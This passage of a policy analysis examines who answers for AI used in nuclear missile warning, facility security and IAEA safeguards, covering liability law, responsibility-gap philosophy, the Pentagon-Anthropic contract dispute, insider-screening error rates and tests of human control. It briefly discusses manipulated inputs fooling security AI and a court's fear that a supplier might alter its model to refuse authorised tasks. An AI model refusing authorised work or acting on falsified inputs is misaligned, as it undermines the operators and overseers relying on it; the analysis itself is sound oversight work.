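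The directive may have changed since. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. This appears to be the order Weaver (2026) described on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, which would put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revision.

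The Just Security article explains why a revision could matter for decision support. Its author is unsure how the directive would classify AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action, and he wants the Pentagon to settle this. He also describes a commander who approves a drone attack on a formation of tanks. The formation scatters, and the drones pursue individual tanks and violate the law of war. It is uncertain whether the commander would be responsible, because the drones went beyond the attack he approved. The general in the invented case has a similar excuse, since he approved a program and not its assessment of one night's data. But he had a report that listed the failures the testers had not measured.

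The Pentagon has written a clearer rule for computer code. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI has generated or modified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat such code as unverified, have a person approve changes that affect safety, and record the models and important datasets they used. The instruction covers how teams write software but not what the finished software reports. A similar rule for missile warning would class the program's rating as unverified until someone had compared it with sensor data, and would name the person responsible for the comparison.

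### Suing the supplier

The burned mechanic would probably get nothing by suing the government. Since 1950 the US Supreme Court has barred service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service. He could sue the contractor instead, but it could raise the government contractor defence, which the Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). Under this defence, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

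The hypothetical contractor would have a strong defence because it disclosed its rule about weak radar tracks, but the defence would fail if it had hidden the rule. This gives suppliers a good reason to be candid, though it may also protect a supplier that puts a warning deep in a manual that nobody at the duty desk has read. If the software learns from data, the government may have specified how often it should be right without approving, or even knowing, how it reaches its results. A plaintiff could then argue that the government never approved the faulty feature.

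Suppliers have had even more protection in combat. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes* sued the American government and the companies that supplied the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both under a law that preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime. Courts have since disagreed about how far this immunity protects contractors, and it may not cover a false alarm in peacetime. A 1958 law also lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. With such a promise in place, taxpayers might pay for a supplier's mistake even if a lawsuit against the supplier succeeded.

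### Secrecy and the president's sole authority

Nobody can hold an officer or supplier accountable without knowing what happened, and almost everything about the hypothetical alarm would be secret. An inspector general or a congressional committee could investigate behind closed doors. Senators Hart and Goldwater did so after the false alarms of 1980 and published their findings. Private plaintiffs have fewer options because the government can ask a court to exclude secret evidence, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot continue without it.

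The Supreme Court recognised the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when widows of men killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, citing secret equipment on board. When the report became public decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment. A government that investigates its own warning system has the same opportunity to hide an embarrassing mistake by calling it a military secret.

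Secrecy can also hurt the officer, who has the least power. If investigators cannot discuss the program's design or test results in an open hearing, they may be able to describe only the officer's decision.

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. Advisers can recommend waiting but cannot require it. This makes it easy to name the person responsible for the final choice, and it fits Russia's view, recorded by the Arms Control Association, that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. In the invented case, however, this would make the president responsible despite knowing the least about the program, and everyone below could say they had only advised.

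The president is also the hardest person to punish. In 1982 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages for their official acts. In 2024 it gave them absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, which would probably include commanding the armed forces. Congress can remove a president only if two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, and voters can act only if the president runs again and they know about the alert.

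The president is still accountable for earlier decisions. Presidents have years to decide what software may do in the warning system, which tests it must pass, and how confident a duty officer must be before forces go on alert. An inquiry limited to the nine minutes would miss the period when the president had a real choice.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that cases like this one can cause harm that nobody deserves blame for. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may escape the control of both its maker and its operator. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

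Robert Sparrow reached a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and they cannot foresee the choices of a machine built to make its own. The commander who sent it cannot control those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he considers it wrong to use these weapons at all.

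Critics reply that people chose to use the machine. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), points out that armies already divide responsibility among people who give orders, set limits and carry out tasks. Developers, officers and civilian leaders can each answer for their own decisions about a weapon, even if none controls every shot. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

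Matthias's argument does not fit the invented case well, because the program had stopped learning before it entered service and its developers had deliberately written the rule that caused the error. If the program had instead learned by itself to trust weak radar tracks after a satellite alarm, and nobody had noticed, the particular error would have been unforeseeable. But the general would still have known that no one had measured joint failures, and people can be to blame for taking a risk even when they cannot predict exactly how it will turn out.

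A real gap in accountability would exist only if everyone had done their job well. If the testers had measured joint failures thoroughly, the general had added a direct radar feed, and the false alarm had come from a combination of events that no reasonable test would include, nobody would deserve blame. But the same is true when a bridge built to a sensible standard collapses in an unprecedented flood. Whether AI makes such accidents more common depends partly on how well testers can examine it, since even careful people have fewer chances to find a fault in opaque software.

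Sparrow's argument is even harder to apply, because he wrote about weapons that select their own targets, whereas a person made each decision in the invented case. A critic could answer that the officer's choice was a formality. That would be a good reason not to blame her, but it would not excuse the people who left her without the radar data.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes several problems that the word "gap" can refer to. The table applies their categories to the case.

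| Kind of gap | What is missing | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who fairly deserves blame | Mostly absent; the general accepted a known omission |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to others | Present; the officer can explain only that the rating was high |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | Large; both the program and the inquiry are secret |
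| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and have the will and ability to carry them out | Present; the testers left the risk to the general, who left it to the duty desk |

Better technical explanations would help the officer but would do little for the public if the government kept them secret. *AI In The Line Of Fire* argues that transparent software reduces the responsibility gap by making decisions easier to analyse afterwards. In nuclear command, this transparency would mostly help investigators with security clearances. The fourth problem is easier to fix, because a government can write down who must measure joint failures and who must reject the program if nobody has measured them.

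Another problem with the word "gap" is that the wrong person might take the blame, rather than no one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents with automated systems, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology rather than a person. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often this happens, but the Soviet reprimand of Petrov fits the pattern, since his assessment had been correct.

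Amoroso and colleagues instead describe operators who expect to be blamed personally if they wrongly override a system, but to be able to blame the AI if they follow its bad advice. The duty officer would therefore have felt safer passing the warning on, especially since rejecting a true warning could lead to millions of deaths. If Elish is right, following the program might not have protected the officer from blame afterwards. Both accounts can be true, because officers may defer to a machine to avoid blame and be blamed anyway.

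Schulzke best explains who deserves blame in the invented case, and Elish best explains who would probably receive it. The most likely injustice is that the officer loses her post while the record of the general accepting the program stays classified.

### What a supplier's terms can and cannot secure

A supplier could try to prevent such a case by restricting how the military uses its product. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested that approach. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military was using Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and support cyberwarfare. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes".

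Reliable reporting connects the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic to nuclear weapons mainly through a hypothetical question about missile defence. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

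*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post account published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the conversation to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. According to The Republic, Michael later described a similar case on a podcast, with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. All these versions concern shooting missiles down, not deciding whether a warning is true or whether to launch nuclear weapons. A senior defence official told the Post that no policy under consideration would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

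Both sides' terms would have allowed the hypothetical warning program. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have applied, because the program is not an autonomous weapon and does not spy on Americans. "All lawful purposes" would have permitted it because hardly any law governs such software. A supplier that wanted to prevent this kind of accident would need a term requiring the buyer to complete specific tests of a warning system before using it.

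A written restriction may also have little force. In late February, Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise included wording that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to gain broader authority over Claude. Rival suppliers further weakened Anthropic's position, since xAI had by then accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and officials said other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work.

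On 27 February the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company sued under two laws and got opposite results. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" and found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

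ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but thought these made no difference to the risk. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon has a legal ground for excluding a supplier that can enforce its restrictions through the product itself.

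It is reasonable to fear that a nuclear warning program could stop working during an alert, or need a call to its maker, and leave officers without information when they had only minutes. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. This is a strong argument against giving a company a veto in a crisis, but a weaker one for leaving the rules to the Pentagon, because the public can hardly hold officials accountable for software it has never heard of. Albergotti cites a Lawfare article arguing that Congress should set the terms for military AI, instead of leaving them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a chief executive.

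A supplier has more legitimate influence before the program enters service. It can refuse to sell the program for tasks on which the program has not been tested, show known weaknesses on the operator's screen as well as in the manual, and require the buyer to report failures. The contract could also require the military to preserve the program's records after a false alarm and to let the supplier's engineers give evidence to a cleared investigator. In the invented case, those records would show that the program had relaxed its standard for radar tracks before the duty officer received the warning.

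## Who answers for AI that protects nuclear material and facilities

The law assigns the main duties for protecting nuclear material and facilities before anything goes wrong, whereas an inquiry has to work out who was responsible after a failure in nuclear command. But binding international rules contain almost nothing about AI, and most documents that discuss it in detail are only advice.

### The state, the regulator, the operator and the IAEA

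The central treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states adopted in 1979. It required them to protect nuclear material during international transport and to treat its theft as a crime. In 2005 they agreed on an amendment, in force since 2016, that extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use and storage. By April 2025, 28 of the convention's 165 parties had not ratified the amendment (Nilsson, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*).

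The amendment sets out 12 principles for a national system. The state must pass the necessary laws, assess the threat and establish a regulator, which the treaty calls the competent authority. A site's licensed operator has the prime responsibility for protecting it. These principles apply only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", and the treaty excludes nuclear material and facilities that serve military purposes.

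The IAEA has far less power over security than over safeguards. It publishes guidance and provides services when a state asks for them. It cannot inspect a site's defences uninvited or penalise a government that protects its material badly.

An operator that installs AI keeps its legal duties. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that once a machine makes decisions, a human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour. That fairly describes a guard who had no means of noticing a fault, but not the licence holder, because the same regulators require it to demonstrate that it has controlled its risks.

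In most countries with nuclear power, treaties or national laws make the operator pay for nuclear damage even if nobody proves it was at fault, and they largely shield suppliers from claims. If a saboteur got past an AI camera and caused a radiation release, the neighbours would claim against the operator. Under the 1963 Vienna Convention, the operator could usually recover the money from the camera's maker only if their written contract provided for it. These rules help victims get paid, but they give the maker little financial reason to prevent the camera from missing intruders.

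### What the software decides at a site

| Use | What the AI decides | What a person has to confirm | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and intrusion detection | Whether a movement is a person, an animal or the wind | That an intruder is there | Guards set out too late | Wasted patrols; guards who stop believing alarms |
| Radiation alarms | Whether a reading fits a harmless source | What the source is, using a second instrument | Material leaves the site or crosses a border | A delay and a search; exposure of private medical facts |
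| Insider screening | Whose records or behaviour look unusual | Whether there is an innocent explanation | A thief or saboteur keeps their access | A worker may lose access, pay or reputation |
| Material accounting | Whether transactions or small losses look abnormal | Whether material is missing, by measuring it again | A slow theft continues | Work stops while staff recount |
| Computer security | Whether network traffic or plant data look abnormal | Whether an attack is under way, before disconnecting equipment | Operators act on falsified readings | Staff disconnect equipment that the plant needs |

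A break-in at an American weapons plant shows how nuisance alarms can weaken security, although it did not involve AI. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and painted slogans on the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to the alarms and that an important camera had been out of order for months. Frequent false alarms had made the guards less alert. The first guard to reach the activists lost his job, although managers had delayed the repairs.

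Software that filtered out alarms caused by wildlife might have helped those guards take a real alarm seriously. But if it had mistaken the activists for deer and suppressed the alarm, no guard would have looked. The operator would have to answer for a decision that nobody on duty knew the software had made. A safer design would have the software rank alarms and guards still review even the lowest-ranked ones.

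Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, note that face-recognition doors and patrol robots often make immediate decisions with limited human intervention. They want operators to keep a backup method of checking identity, test the equipment in different light and weather, and suspend it if it works less well for some groups of people. Wrongly admitting an intruder may leave no sign of a mistake, whereas a worker who is wrongly refused entry will complain immediately.

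Radiation detectors also react to harmless sources, such as ceramics, fertiliser and patients who have recently had a medical scan. Software can compare the energies of the radiation with those of known sources and suggest a match. But a smuggler could hide nuclear material in a shipment that gives off harmless radiation, so the officer needs to confirm that the suggested source is present and that it accounts for the whole reading.

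In material accounting, the amount of material a plant measures never exactly matches its books, because every measurement has some error. A patient thief can exploit this by repeatedly taking amounts too small to distinguish from that error. Software can learn how material normally moves around a plant and flag transactions that do not fit. Baweja and colleagues want operators to test the software against both sudden and gradual thefts and to keep using traditional accounting alongside it.

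They also want operators to keep accounting data separate from staff evaluations, so that a program doesn't count every bookkeeping error against an employee. But a suspicious transaction usually names an employee, so a real investigation will eventually need both sets of records. The operator should decide in advance who may approve combining them and what evidence that person needs.

AI can monitor a plant's data for signs that an attacker has falsified them. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security* (IAEA magazine, 2023), Hewes warns that bad training data or manipulated inputs can make the AI give false readings too. Scott Purvis, who manages information in the agency's nuclear security division, told Hewes that the problem is worst when a model replaces direct measurements or people's experience of a particular facility. He thought it impractical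 to trust such a system without first thoroughly understanding how it reaches its decisions.

### Binding rules and advice

The three regulators' paper sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much they do without a person. If a failure could seriously affect safety or security but people have time to verify the output, the regulators want a robust check. If there is no time to verify it, either the AI must work properly or more reliable equipment must limit the damage. By this test, a program that accounts for nuclear material is easier to justify than an automatic vault door, because staff can recount the material before they accuse anyone.

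The regulators state that there is currently no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. They therefore recommend using the simplest suitable technology, with conventional equipment to keep the AI's outputs within safe limits. They also share the concern that people stop checking a system that is usually right. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, but they cannot do this with an opaque model. The paper is useful for anticipating what an inspector might ask, but the regulators state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

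The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) offers general guidance on designing, introducing and maintaining AI systems, with chapters on data, human factors, risk and explainability. It describes adoption in nuclear power as still limited to pilot projects and small-scale deployment. An editorial note states that the recommendations are experts' opinions, not a consensus of member states, and that the publication "does not address questions of responsibility, legal or otherwise". Such disclaimers are common, but this one means that an operator cannot use the publication to settle who answers for a mistake.

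Hewes reports that IAEA guidance on computer security includes human checks to help facilities decide which processes AI can automate and which still need oversight. The agency also coordinated a project in which researchers from 13 countries worked on detecting cyberattacks at nuclear facilities. A newer project will look for vulnerabilities in the AI itself, develop protections and create training for staff, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. However, Nilsson found that, as of April 2025, the agency's published security guidance did not yet address AI directly.

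Baweja and colleagues' checklists are the most practical of these documents. They cover six kinds of system, from identity checks to material accounting, and set out steps for organisations to take on accountability, fairness, privacy, security, explanation, safety and performance. Their strictest rule is that no one should use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, though AI may give information to the professionals who judge whether a worker is trustworthy. This distinction is hard to maintain because the checklists also cover programs that give each person a risk score, which a busy manager could easily read as a prediction.

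| Text | Whom it binds | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical protection convention and its amendment | States that have joined each of them | Nothing specific |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members, which must account for and secure nuclear material | Nothing specific |
| National laws and licence conditions | Operators | Varies by country |
| IAEA nuclear security guidance | Nobody, unless a state makes it compulsory | No direct treatment by April 2025 |
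| Canadian, British and US regulators' paper | Nobody | General principles |
| IAEA publication on nuclear power | Nobody | General guidance |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory checklists | Nobody | Steps for each use |

Advice can become binding when a government writes it into a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, wants buyers to protect nuclear material according to IAEA recommendations, and Nilsson notes that many governments have made the group's guidelines a condition of export licences. A regulator could do the same with a checklist by adding it to an operator's licence.

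The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, requires risk management, good data practices and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include many programs for monitoring workers. But it exempts systems that serve only national security, and governments may disagree about whether staff screening at a civil power station qualifies. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

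Nilsson doubts that states need to revise the physical protection convention, because its principles on threats, layers of defence and quality assurance are broad enough to cover AI, and the technology would change during negotiations. This is convincing on how duties are allocated. But the principles contain no limit on how many intruders an operator's camera may miss, and no procedure for a worker to challenge a risk score. National regulators could fill those gaps much faster than a treaty conference.

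Two bodies have begun preparatory work. In April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, reported on an exercise in which experts examined a mock case of AI monitoring a power plant in real time (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications*, from the IEC, which sets international electrical standards, proposes a working group to develop standards for nuclear AI.

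### Forty-one flagged workers

Insider screening matters because insiders have carried out or helped with nearly every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, according to a study that Baweja and colleagues cite. But malicious insiders, like nuclear attacks, are so rare that most alarms about them will be false.

Suppose a site has 2,000 staff, one of whom plans to steal material. A program flags a malicious insider 90 per cent of the time and an innocent worker 2 per cent of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 insiders and 40 of the 1,999 innocent workers:

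(1 × 0.90) + (1,999 × 0.02) ≈ 41 people

Only about one in 45 of the people flagged would be the insider. The program also has a one in ten chance of missing the insider, so a site that relaxed its other precautions could become less safe.

The example makes the program look more accurate than it may be, because it assumes that the site has an insider. If only one site in 100 had one, the program would still flag about 40 people at each site, and only about one in 4,400 of the people flagged across all sites would be a real threat. For half the flags to be correct at a site that did have an insider, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.045 per cent, or one innocent worker in 2,200.

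Developers could not easily prove such a rate, or even the 90 per cent detection rate, because they have so few real cases to test against. Baweja and colleagues mention an experiment in which a program identified suspicious activity with 99 per cent accuracy in a computer model of a research reactor, but they warn that such rates may not hold in practice when the event is rare. They call performance a "potentially insurmountable" obstacle for programs that score trustworthiness.

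An average can also hide unfairness. Suppose 400 of the workers have irregular shifts and the program wrongly flags 6 per cent of them, but only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would wrongly flag 24 shift workers and 16 others. The overall rate would still be 2 per cent, but a fifth of the staff would receive 60 per cent of the false accusations. Murphy and Barr describe a similar disparity in *Responsibly Harnessing the Power of AI*. Error rates in commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

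The program may still be useful if a flag leads only to a quiet check of the facts. An investigator can call a university about a doubtful diploma without harming anyone. Suspending all 41 people would be unjust and could leave the site short of trained staff. An operator should therefore respond to a flag only in ways that a one-in-45 suspicion can justify.

### What a wrongly flagged worker should be able to expect

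Suppose one of the 40 is a technician who has begun entering the plant at unusual hours because she swaps shifts to care for her father. The program has data on when she opens doors, but not on why. The table combines steps from Baweja and colleagues' checklists with ordinary standards of fair procedure.

| Step | Who must act | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Supplier and operator | A record of the behaviour that triggered it, kept apart from any guess about her motive |
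| First review | Two or more trained reviewers | A search for ordinary explanations before anyone treats her as a suspect |
| Temporary limits | Security manager | Protection for the site; for her, limits no wider or longer than the doubt requires |
| Interview | Reviewing official | The factual grounds, a chance to answer, and a medical review if her health may explain the behaviour |
| Decision | An official named in advance | Written reasons that do not rest on the score alone |
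| Appeal | Someone who took no part in the decision | A fresh look at the evidence and the power to reverse the result |
| Record | Operator | Correction of the entry, including copies sent to other sites |
| Follow-up | Operator, supplier and regulator | A count of false flags, a repair if a pattern appears, and an inspection to check it |

The advice is weakest on appeals. None of the six checklists provides for an appeal, although several call for human review before a decision. A reviewer who has already accepted the program's suspicion may find it hard to reconsider. Murphy and Barr cite a Harvard study of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, which found that the ability to appeal was a recurring element. They also note that organisations' ethical commitments have generally lacked strong enforcement.

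Some workers have firmer rights. Under the American rule on access to power reactors, as it stood in 2025, someone who loses unescorted access can learn the grounds, provide more information and ask for an impartial internal review. The operator cannot restore access during the review. This protects the plant if the suspicion is correct, but an innocent worker may be unable to do her job for weeks. If her manager instead moves her to a less sensitive post, she might not get a review, because the operator has not formally denied her access.

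A worker with a government security clearance has less chance of persuading a court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Agencies hold their own hearings, but an outside judge will rarely decide whether the original suspicion was reasonable.

European data protection law gives people some protection against significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A technician could try the same argument about a security score that her employer followed automatically. The government might answer that national security allows it to restrict her rights.

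Operators also have a legitimate reason to withhold details. A real insider who learned that the program flags three night visits in a month could make only two. But the operator can tell the technician which visits caused concern without revealing the threshold. She needs to know which visits they were to show that she had swapped shifts, and a full description of the model would be of little use to her.

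Correcting the record matters even if she keeps her job. If the old flag stays in the data, the program may treat it as grounds for suspicion next year, and so may another plant if she applies there. The operator should mark the alert as false and send the correction to everyone who received the alert. Whether she can recover lost pay will depend on her contract and local employment law. Unless the operator counts the people it clears, it won't learn the program's false-positive rate.

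### How AI supports safeguards

In safeguards, suspicion falls on a state rather than a worker. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports that AI already helps the agency find and prioritise relevant public information and review surveillance footage. Analysts then examine the images and documents the AI selects.

According to the summary, AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. This is stricter than keeping a human in the loop, because it bars AI from proposing a conclusion at all. The workshop drew on 30 outside experts, and the summary carries the usual disclaimer, so the limit is not a legal obligation. But it fits the legal structure, in which the agency's officials draw conclusions from the evidence and the Director General reports to the 35-member Board of Governors.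 The Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement and refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

The experts also said that analysts need a system that cites the documents it has used, because language models hallucinate. They suggested that smaller, more transparent programs may work better for sorting text. They also said the agency should build its own tests for programs that analyse satellite images, because a program that recognises buildings in ordinary photographs may fail on a partly hidden nuclear site.

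These precautions help analysts check what the program selects more than what it leaves out. If it ranks an important photograph 10,000th, analysts may never see it. The agency would then sign a conclusion that depended partly on the ranking, even though the program had recommended nothing. Its staff can reduce this risk by regularly examining a random sample of the material the program ranked low.

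### What an accused state may demand

Suppose the software detects trucks arriving at an undeclared building, and analysts suspect that the state is enriching uranium there. Under the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, the agency must let the state clarify the matter before drawing a conclusion. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before reporting that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted.

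The state may ask the Board to consider how the agency is applying the agreement and may take part in the discussion. It can take some disputes to arbitration, but not a Board finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion. These agreements also don't give the state an express right to inspect the agency's software, training data or confidential sources.

Iran faced this problem before modern AI. In 2008 the IAEA asked it about documents that appeared to describe work related to nuclear weapons. Other governments had supplied the documents, and the agency reported that it did not have permission to give Iran copies of some of them. Iran called the documents fabricated. The agency had good reason to ask its questions and protect its sources, but a state can hardly answer in detail about documents it is not allowed to keep and examine.

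If an AI system's score became part of the evidence, a state would find it even harder to answer a suspicion that it had diverted nuclear material. A state can respond to a satellite photograph by inviting inspectors into the building, but it cannot meaningfully respond to a program's estimate that diversion is 87 per cent likely. If software has only helped an analyst find the photograph, the state can dispute the photograph without understanding the program. The agency should therefore base its questions on evidence that a person can examine without relying on the software's score.

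The agency should also record how AI contributed. If an AI program had searched one state's social media far more thoroughly than another's, that state could have been singled out unfairly even if the photograph the program found was authentic. The accused state would have reason to ask the Board whether the agency had applied the same standard to every state.

### The American ethics framework

In *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, Murphy and Barr, researchers from the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest laboratory and Y-12 complex, describe a framework they adapted from a certification scheme of the engineering association IEEE. It assesses transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and lists the evidence an organisation needs to show that it has met each goal.

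They tested the framework on an imaginary system, set in 2031, that would track vehicles in satellite video and work out where they had come from. It would then search public records, scientific publications and social media for information about those places. A top-level program would combine the results and make recommendations about the likelihood that a state was misusing or diverting nuclear material. That is a larger role than the IAEA's 2025 workshop summary allows, since an estimate of the likelihood of diversion is very close to a recommended conclusion.

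Fifteen experts discussed the system at an online workshop in September 2022. On average they thought it would have a medium impact on the people and states concerned, but they rated its searches of social media and public records as high impact. Fake profiles could mislead the system, and it could confuse two people with the same name. The experts wanted the IAEA to define the system's purpose clearly, keep records for audits, let people intervene, and check regularly for bias. They also saw value in ways to correct and compensate for bias, which might help the agency respond to a state that complained of discrimination.

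The participants also considered what might reassure states that feared a false accusation, misuse of their data or unclear accountability. They favoured clear governance, an explanation of how the system works, and plans for protecting confidential information even after the IAEA retires the software. Several of these measures match existing agency practice, such as human review and quality control, so the agency could adopt them without a new treaty.

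All the participants came from the US Energy Department community, so the workshop collected Americans' ideas about what other governments would want. An expert from a country under investigation might have ranked access to evidence, or a right to challenge the program's use, much higher. Murphy and Barr recommend including international participants in future work. Certification could then show that the agency had followed agreed procedures, but a country under investigation would still need a chance to contest the evidence in its own case.

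## How human control could be tested and checked

The IAEA can count a country's nuclear material, but no international body inspects how a country would decide to use its nuclear weapons. Evidence that people really control that decision has to come first from the government that promised human control.

An officer may pass on a warning because the sensor data support it, or only because the software rated it as serious. An observer can't tell which, but testers can find out by changing the rating and leaving the data alone. Suppose officers assess 100 recorded events, none of them an attack, and the testers secretly raise the software's rating from low to high in 50 of them. If the officers report an attack in 45 of those 50 events and in only two of the others, they are following the rating, even though they reviewed every event.

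### What a fail-safe review can find

The fail-safe review is the broadest tool a government has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants these reviews to be comprehensive, independent and periodic. The United States completed one in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another in the defence law for fiscal 2022, to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the command network, and the systems that detect and assess an attack.

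That scope is wide enough to include software that merges warning data. But the detailed findings are secret, so outsiders do not know how closely the reviewers examined machine learning or what the Pentagon changed afterwards.

In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews designed with AI in mind. She thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier safety work: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. If she is right, reviewers can no longer rely on a design manual to tell them what a program will do. They would have to run the program on new data, watch how officers use it, and state which situations they cannot reproduce in tests.

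Williams also wants governments to find out where AI is already in use. This could be the most valuable part of a review if the team also looked for AI in the systems that feed into nuclear command.

The review team is hard to assemble. Williams points out that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Reviewers also need security clearances, and many of the people who hold them have worked for the commands under review. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by letting a congressional or parliamentary committee choose some of the reviewers and receive the full classified report.

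A review every ten years may suit a missile silo, but a supplier might update an AI system every few months. A government could require each retrained program to go through the tests again before entering service, as if it were new. This would delay improvements, including repairs to security flaws.

### Limits, second sources and records

A general promise of human control is harder to test than a limit on a particular function. Su and colleagues found that states have not yet defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight. A government could list these actions for its own forces. The list might bar software from raising the alert level, sending a warning past the duty desk, or discarding a missile track without keeping it where an officer can see it. Testers would then try to make the software do each of these things.

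VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who argues that without limits on what AI may do, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. But a list of limits covers only the risks its drafters thought of. For example, a program that cannot raise the alert level may still present the case for raising it so strongly that no commander refuses.

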